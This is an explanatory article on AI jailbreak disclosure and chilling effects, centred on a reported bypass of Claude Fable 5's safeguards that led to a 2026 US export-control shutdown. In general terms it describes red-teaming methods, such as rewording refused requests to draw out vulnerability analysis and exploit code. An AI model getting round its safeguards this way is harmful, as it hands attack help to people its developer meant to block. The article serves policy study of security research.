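# Chilling effects when reported AI jailbreaks lead to government or company crackdowns

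## Jailbreaks, disclosure and what a chilling effect is

AI companies try to stop their models from helping with tasks such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do something its developer tried to block. People outside the companies look for jailbreaks, and some report or publish what they find. Companies and governments sometimes respond with restrictions. In the most drastic case so far, in June 2026, US export controls led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline for more than two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the standoff as ending in a fragile truce. Critics say such restrictions go further than the danger warrants and discourage people from looking for flaws or speaking up about them. Computer security researchers and software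 makers had much the same dispute long before chatbots.

### Safeguards and the ways around them

Developers protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse dangerous requests and add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. They also monitor use for patterns of misuse, ban the accounts behind it, and limit who can use the model. Anthropic restricted access in this way in June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while a small group of trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

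A company can retrain a classifier within weeks of a jailbreak report, but this also affects ordinary users, because classifiers refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and added 0.38% to the refusal rate on harmless requests. A later design brought refusals of harmless requests down to 0.05% in a month of real traffic, with about 1% more computing.

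Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A person can therefore get past the safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks only one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, unblocks a whole class of them.

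Xander Davies is a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information, unlike getting a model to say something toxic once. The nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's definition has no such threshold. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether the same finding belongs in the most alarming category.

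### Why every model has some

Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and test results so far support this. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The institute later found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In July 2026, its testers needed only hours to find universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

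Part of the reason is that jailbreaks work through ordinary language rather than a faulty line of code, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, so a developer has no single defect to remove. The other part is the trade-off above, in which a developer could block far more attacks by refusing far more requests of every kind. UK AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack; resistance depended on the effort its developer had put into defences.

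The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert broke one model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other's took more than 7 hours and a newly invented jailbreak. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombined known techniques, ran it against four leading models of summer 2026, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak this way. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked across every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

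GPT-5.6 Sol thus resisted FAR.AI's toolkit in the same month that the British institute jailbroke it within hours. The results are compatible because FAR.AI measured resistance to a low-effort attacker recombining known methods, and its researchers warn that a skilled person would find more weaknesses. A company or minister therefore learns little from hearing only that "someone has jailbroken the model". They also need to know how much work the jailbreak took and what the model produced.

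### Why outsiders look

Before release, developers test their own models and invite selected outsiders to test them too. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and 21 co-authors make the case for uninvited testers as well. They argue that a company's own team may be too small and too uniform to foresee what millions of users in many countries will try, and that a company that chooses its own examiners has a conflict of interest. (Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it to find its weaknesses.) They list many flaws that outsiders found in released models, including safeguards that worked worse in less widely spoken languages.

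Outside testers can also compare safeguards across companies. A developer usually compares a new model with its own previous one, which does not show whether a rival's safeguards are better. FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions because no company was publishing that comparison.

Some testers want a reward, credit, or a fix for a product they use. Others want attention, or revenge on a company that ignored them. Legal rules and company policies mostly concern testers' conduct rather than these motives. The US Department of Justice defines good-faith security research as testing meant to find or correct a flaw, done in a way meant to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend that definition from security flaws to any behaviour that a model's usage policy forbids.

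### Four routes for a finding

Someone who has found a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, and how soon.

A **private report to the developer** gives the only party able to change the safeguards a chance to do so before others learn the method. Attackers learn nothing from the report, though any who have found the same method on their own can keep using it until the developer fixes the problem. Rival companies whose models have the same weakness aren't told either, nor are users or governments, and a non-disclosure agreement can keep the information from them permanently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper, who has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, criticise this secrecy and write that the agreements attached to some reward programmes protect the companies' reputations more than the public (Barton-Cooper and Gleave,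 2026).

Reporting a flaw to a company also depends on the company having a way to receive reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies welcomed company programmes for reporting safeguard bypasses but warned that sorting and managing the reports could be a heavy burden, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies left open how public such programmes should be.

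A **private report to a government** lets officials warn several developers at once, test their fixes and press a slow company to act. Attackers learn nothing unless the report leaks. But officials also have the power to restrict the product, and the finder cannot control what they do. Some governments require reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days since September 2021. The same rules forbid researchers to publish details before a fix is available, or to share them with any overseas organisation except the maker.

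**Coordinated disclosure** is the usual compromise in computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer, directly or through a go-between, and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. The best-known go-between, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports since 1988. The delay gives defenders time to respond before the full details are published, by which point the details are less useful to attackers.

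The disclosure bargain fits AI imperfectly. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can update the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for millions of people to install a patch. With an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, the developer cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded, so an embargo doesn't give it time to fix them. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs a fix from each company.

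AI testers have responded by leaving details out of even their final public reports. FAR.AI sent leading developers the full version of its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), before release. The public version omits operational details, which governments, developers and established security researchers may request. Maple and colleagues likewise published their scores but withheld the prompts and code, keeping the evidence for auditors and trusted researchers. Withholding this material denies attackers a ready-made tool, but it also prevents unknown researchers from checking the results, which is a loss in a field where people argue about how serious each finding is.

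**Immediate publication** informs every defender at once and puts pressure on the developer to act, but it also informs attackers before any fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this unsafe for a powerful jailbreak, but report that many finders post on the social network X anyway because the alternative is often permanent silence. How much an attacker gains depends on how new the method is. FAR.AI's team found the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in public forums and code repositories, and estimates that a person could locate them in about fifteen minutes. Reposting those helps attackers little, but publishing a new universal jailbreak against a well-defended model would help them more.

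### The chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear punishment or cannot tell what is allowed. People who test AI models face both problems. Testers have to try to get harmful output from a model, which usage policies forbid. The company may respond by closing the tester's account or, in principle, by suing. Losing the account can be harmful on its own, because researchers often need it for other work.

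Longpre and colleagues describe two kinds of loss. Some researchers don't run a test, or wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. Others run it but share the result late, or only with a few friends. They also describe researchers choosing safer subjects because the dangerous ones might get them into trouble. Their evidence comes from informal discussion among themselves and colleagues, and they were campaigning for safe harbors, meaning promises that good-faith research will not lead to lawsuits or bans. Their account is therefore useful for understanding how a chill works, but it is weak evidence of how common it is.

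Companies write these rules to deter criminals, and deterring criminals is not a chilling effect. But members of the same group argue in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that the rules may deter the wrong people. Because careful academics obey the terms of service and people planning attacks don't, the attackers may end up knowing more about a model's weaknesses than the people trying to fix them.

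### Two claims that need separate evidence

The fear that reports bring crackdowns and crackdowns bring silence joins two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The claim that jailbreak reports cause restrictions needs more evidence than a report followed by a restriction, because a government that already wanted to rein in a company might use a jailbreak as an opportunity to do so. Other relevant evidence includes the stated reasons for the restriction and the reports that were not followed by one. Such reports are easy to overlook, but there must be many possible examples, since UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

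The other claim is that restrictions reduce later testing or disclosure. Evaluating it requires evidence on how many researchers test afterwards, what they test, whether they report and how soon. This evidence is hard to collect because studies that were never run leave no record. Counts of published jailbreaks can also mislead, since they may fall because models have become harder to break or because finders have moved to private channels. Changes in the law can shift these counts too, which is why *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense*, a study of whether AI helps companies find software flaws, includes a check on whether China had tightened its disclosure rules during the study period.

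A crackdown does not necessarily reduce reporting. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic opened a new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which could bring in more reports than before. A chill can also have other causes. In March 2024, more than two years before the shutdown, Longpre and colleagues described one that they blamed on company rules and uncertainty.

### Three tests of proportion

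Whether a restriction is disproportionate is a third matter, and one can judge it without knowing whether anybody was chilled.

**How much harm does the bypass add beyond existing tools?** The baseline is what an attacker could already do with a search engine, ordinary software or a less guarded model. Anthropic puts the gain over this baseline, which it calls "capability gain", first in a draft scheme for scoring jailbreaks. If an attacker can get the same information from a rival model for $58, fixing the jailbreak in a stronger model achieves little by itself. This reasoning doesn't apply to abilities that only the strongest models have, which are the ones that worry governments. The added harm also depends on the quality of the jailbroken answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks made the model less capable, cutting its score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to as low as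 32%. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, by contrast, produced information nearly as accurate as a similar model would give without safeguards.

**How broad is the restriction?** A company can block one technique, close one account, tighten a filter for everybody or withdraw the model. Breadth here means how many people and uses unrelated to the bypass the measure affects. A measure can also affect more people in practice than it legally covers. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and so cut off all users. Withdrawing a model from everyone may still be reasonable if a jailbreak gives attackers a large new ability and no fix is expected soon.

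**Was a narrower fix available?** A narrower fix usually means retraining a classifier to catch the reported method, which causes some more false alarms. People disagree about how often that works. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They may both be right, about different jailbreaks. Timing also complicates the test, because a fix that takes two weeks to build won't be ready on the day an official has to decide. It is fair to judge the official on what they could have found out by then, including by asking the developer.

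## How a reported jailbreak took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By about 10 p.m. that Friday, it had switched both off for all customers worldwide. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A jailbreak report set off the shutdown, though probably not on its own. Much of the story comes from unnamed people close to the company or the White House, whose accounts conflict on some of the most important points.

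### From launch to shutdown

When Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in April, it said the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was its attempt to open a Mythos-class model to everybody. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and met no objection.

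A public jailbreak claim followed almost at once. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* attributes it to Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts findings online. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon were testing Fable 5 in the same week. They reworded a request that the model had refused and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly reported the findings to Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). It is unclear why Amazon ran the tests. Nolan, in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), cites a Politico source who said that the government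 had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The finding reached the government partly by chance, if Herrera and Nolan's sources are right. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps such discussions private.

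The two sides disagree most about Friday 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat the caller did not explain. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

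The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic says it contained no specific details of the security concern. Amodei realised that complying would in effect mean taking the models offline, and called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

### Why an order about foreigners shut off everyone

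Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. US export rules mostly work through published lists of products and destinations, but this kind of letter lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Here the requirement took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

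The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

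US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that evening, and many people reach a model through software built by another company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that a foreign contractor's use of such software could also count as a deemed export. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by cutting off every user.

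Lawyers doubted that the law covered this. The military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and a person who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that access does give technology away, because a rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the answers. The article considers this reply weak because people can also reverse-engineer compiled software with enough work, yet the deemed-export rules exempt it.

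Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown writes that, given the models' reported hacking abilities, the public record offers a basis for the finding of risk, but that a licence requirement for all foreigners worldwide has no precedent. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

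These doubts matter for chilling effects as well as for the lawsuit. No developer could have learned from the published rules that a jailbreak might lead to an export ban, or what kind of jailbreak would be serious enough to cause one.

### What outsiders made of the Amazon paper

Amazon did not publish its paper. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

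According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts took several more manual steps. She argues that the model was finding flaws, repairing them and checking the repairs, as defenders do every day. She predicted that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence.

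Kahn, however, points out in *'Fix this code'* (2026) that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to find flaws. Moussouris was not entirely consistent about what to call the method. In the blog post she denies that such defensive work amounts to a guardrail bypass, but she told TechCrunch that the paper described "a guardrail bypass technique", according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. She explained that other models often answer the plain request, so nobody needs a bypass for them. On that reading, the researchers had found a minor jailbreak, in Anthropic's sense of the term.

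Anthropic then ran its own comparison and found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Its first statement, on 12 June, referred to "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but omitted the exploit code, which the company did not mention until 30 June. Still, anyone with the paper can repeat the comparison, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it.

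Security professionals made the same argument in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it over the weekend after the shutdown. The number of signatories grew from dozens to 126, by SC Media's count, and then to nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, the chief information security officer of Zoom, and a former chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA). The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and noted that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi could review code in the same way. They asked Commerce to lift the order and wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence. Defense One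 (2026) reports that they also wanted enforcement to give companies appropriate time to fix a problem.

The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. Moussouris writes that her fellow signatories had not read the paper, although Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved. Many of them also wanted the model for their own work. SC Media found critics within the profession. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted one another, and that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway because Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing members. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the export order, but complained that some signatories were now playing down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

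In Axios' account of the administration's grievances, Anthropic had made matters worse by enlisting an expert whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, whom President Trump fired as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 for contradicting his claims of election fraud, had then praised the expert, whom Kahn identified as Moussouris. The "radical Democrat" remark came through an unnamed source, and no official is on record as punishing her. But people in government discussed her supposed politics after she read a private paper at a company's request and gave a technical opinion. That may make other experts hesitate when a company asks them to review a disputed jailbreak.

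### What worried the government

Officials had reasons for alarm however good Amazon's bypass was. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated targets that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using those abilities. Officials reasoned that if an American team could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Mythos's abilities also explain why officials left other companies' models alone. An administration official told Axios that those models were not as capable as Mythos.

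Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them overseas. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, and one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the shutdown. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off a global telecoms firm soon after the government asked.

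*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June order. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear which organisation gained access, or how. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

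The administration also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Senior officials told Politico that they had used export controls as a last resort. These claims come from one side of the dispute, and most are anonymous, but Anthropic's own statements show that it treated the finding as minor from the start. Anthropic may have been right about the finding, but it may still have handled a frightened government badly.

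There is also a reasonable argument for acting quickly. The model was already publicly available, and an official who believed that the bypass enabled Mythos-level hacking had to assume that someone might be using it that night. Unlike an attack on a hospital or a bank, a loss of access could be reversed later. How far this justifies the order depends on whether officials had good grounds for their belief, and therefore on what they checked before acting. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but nobody has said publicly how much of this testing came before the letter.

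The earlier quarrels also make it harder to say that the jailbreak report caused the restriction. The Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already worked with fewer safeguards. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards can't explain why those users were restricted, but worry about who was on the Glasswing list could. Axios reported in early July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold while the company had daily technical talks with the government about its release.

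However, Sacks named the jailbreak as the reason, officials demanded a fix for it, and Commerce lifted the controls only after Anthropic supplied one. The jailbreak report most likely determined when the government acted and how harshly, though some limit on Mythos might well have come without it.

### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Liccardo's office, lists the questions.

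The members wanted to know every legal authority Commerce relied on, and whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that Congress set for controls on emerging technology. They asked for the factual basis for the finding of a military-intelligence risk, what tests supported it, and who ran them. They also asked whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. Other questions covered when anyone in government first raised the concern with Anthropic, whether the company got the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what Commerce would require before lifting the order, and who would decide.

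The closest thing to a public answer came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, testified at a House budget hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, does this kind of assessment. The order had not gone through interagency review, which Kessler said "is informed" letters do not require.

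Kessler's answer identified who does the testing and acknowledged the absence of a review, but it did not fully address the members' legal point. They had asked about the procedure for controlling emerging technologies, the second of the letter's two grounds, while Kessler spoke about "is informed" letters in general. In the exchanges that S&P Global describes, Kessler also gave no test results and no comparison with other companies' models. Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they avoided the voluntary review process that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also presented the restrictions as a step toward objective standards across the government.

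### The way back, and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June, and the press reported at the time that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. Anthropic then worked on the narrower task of blocking the specific behaviour in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

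On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organisations were American and that they run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

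Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Around the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and opened a reporting programme on HackerOne.

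The technical fix was a retrained safety classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. She was wrong about that if the 99% figure is accurate, but she was right that a fix would hinder defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. A later Anthropic post on its safeguards lists debugging and the repair of simple flaws among the benign uses its classifiers are not meant to block, so the extra false alarms fall on work the company considers safe.

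The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This does not fit easily with the official's account of rejected fixes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but that this one gap was still worth closing. If so, it was much less critical of the old safeguards than the order suggests.

### Was the order proportionate?

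The first test is how much harm the bypass added beyond existing tools. On the public evidence, it added very little. Anthropic's comparison, Moussouris's reading of the paper and the signatories' experience with other models all support this. These sources are not fully independent, since Moussouris got the paper from Anthropic and signed the letter, but nobody in government has published a competing analysis.

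Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted. Weaker models could find those flaws too, but that does not show what Fable 5 would have found if somebody had used the same wording on important software with deep, unknown flaws. Officials feared that it could find such flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos. Government testers may have tested this, and if their results showed more than Amazon's paper did, the case for the order would be much stronger than it now appears.

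The order was too broad. It cut off all use of Fable 5, which by Anthropic's figure reached hundreds of millions of people, to block one way of examining code. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using the model. The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders the government had earlier approved. Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei makes it hard to accept the defence Commerce could offer, that its letter named only foreign nationals and Anthropic chose to disconnect everyone else.

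Anthropic had no narrower fix ready on 12 June, and it took about two and a half weeks, including time spent on rejected versions, to build a classifier that satisfied the government. Fable 5 already handed some sensitive requests to an older model, however, and that evening Anthropic might have crudely widened that filter for a few weeks. The older model would then have handled most security-related coding, while everyone else kept using Fable 5. Users would have hated this, but far fewer would have lost the model altogether. It is not public whether either side proposed such a stopgap. The administration says it asked for a fix or a pause and got neither, while Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no explanation. If the administration's account is right, Anthropic shares the blame for the lack of a middle option, but a few hours of argument on one Friday was still too little time to be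 sure that none existed.

The order looks disproportionate to the bypass that Amazon demonstrated. But officials had other worries, including the Glasswing list and suspected Chinese access, and whether the order was proportionate to all of them is harder to judge because officials have released so little of their evidence. Sources told Axios that fast-moving technology and bad personal relations had led the government to rush into a broad measure when it needed a precise one.

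### A private report and a public claim

The report that officials cited was private, whereas concerns about jailbreak disclosure usually focus on publication. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Anthropic then described the technique in general terms in its statement announcing the shutdown, and Moussouris and the press supplied the remaining details. A rule against publishing jailbreaks would not have prevented any of these events.

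Pliny's claim, by contrast, was public from the first days after launch. Anthropic disputed it, and Sacks, Lutnick and Kessler do not give it as a reason for the order in their accounts. Sacks pointed to a trusted partner of both the company and the government, a description that fits Amazon. However, CyberScoop reports that a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 also alarmed officials. It does not name the researcher, but if this was Pliny, publication may have added to the pressure.

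Amazon's private report and Pliny's public posts differed in too many ways to serve as an experiment on the effect of secrecy, even though they concerned the same model in the same week and only Amazon's report was followed by a shutdown a day later. Amazon had a written report, a reputation with officials, and a chief executive who could speak to the Treasury secretary the same afternoon, while Pliny had internet posts whose significance the developer denied. The source's standing may explain the different outcomes better than secrecy does.

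The case therefore offers almost no evidence that publishing a jailbreak brings on a crackdown. It does show that reporting one privately doesn't prevent a crackdown, at least when the report reaches a government that already distrusts the developer. A researcher who chooses a careful route still can't fully control whether a report reaches the government. Amazon went to Anthropic first, and the matter escalated only when Jassy raised it with officials.

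Amazon suffered no reported penalty for speaking up, beyond jokes among its own engineers that the company had "snitched". Anthropic and its customers bore the losses, as did Moussouris to a lesser extent, so much of the early worry about silence was about developers. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Security researchers told Axios that companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on, for fear of punishment. Anthropic, at least on paper, has instead become more open, and has now promised to report jailbreaks to officials, including ones that outsiders bring to it in confidence.

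## How the severity of a jailbreak is scored

In June 2026, Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, while US officials treated it as a threat to national security. They had no common measure for judging which view was more accurate. Anthropic later said that the AI industry lacks a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026).

The existence of a jailbreak is a poor reason to restrict a model, because every model has some. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Officials therefore need a way to tell serious findings from trivial ones, as do developers deciding how urgently to retrain a classifier. Being able to estimate severity would also give researchers a better idea of what might follow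 from reporting a finding.

In early July Anthropic published a first draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with other companies. The scale covers only hacking, so a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has no CJS level.

### What software security learned from CVSS

Anthropic took the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades as a common way to describe how bad a flaw is.

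CVSS scores worked poorly when organisations used them to decide what to fix first. The base scores describe how much damage a flaw could do, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security specialists have since built tools to fill these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization is a procedure for deciding how urgently a particular organisation should act. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now adopted this procedure for federal agencies, replacing repair rules based on CVSS scores.

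US officials tied compulsory action to a severity score for ordinary software, where they had far more data than they have for jailbreaks, and then dropped that link. Any government considering a rule such as "at level 3, withdraw the model" therefore has reason to be cautious.

CVSS also doesn't account for whether an attacker could get the same result another way. A flaw that lets an intruder take over a server gets a high score even if the server has five more like it. Scoring on the CJS scale starts by comparing the jailbreak with the alternatives, which makes the scale better suited to judging whether a restriction would achieve anything, but also much harder to apply.

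### The four axes and the five levels

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon the jailbreak could cause harm.

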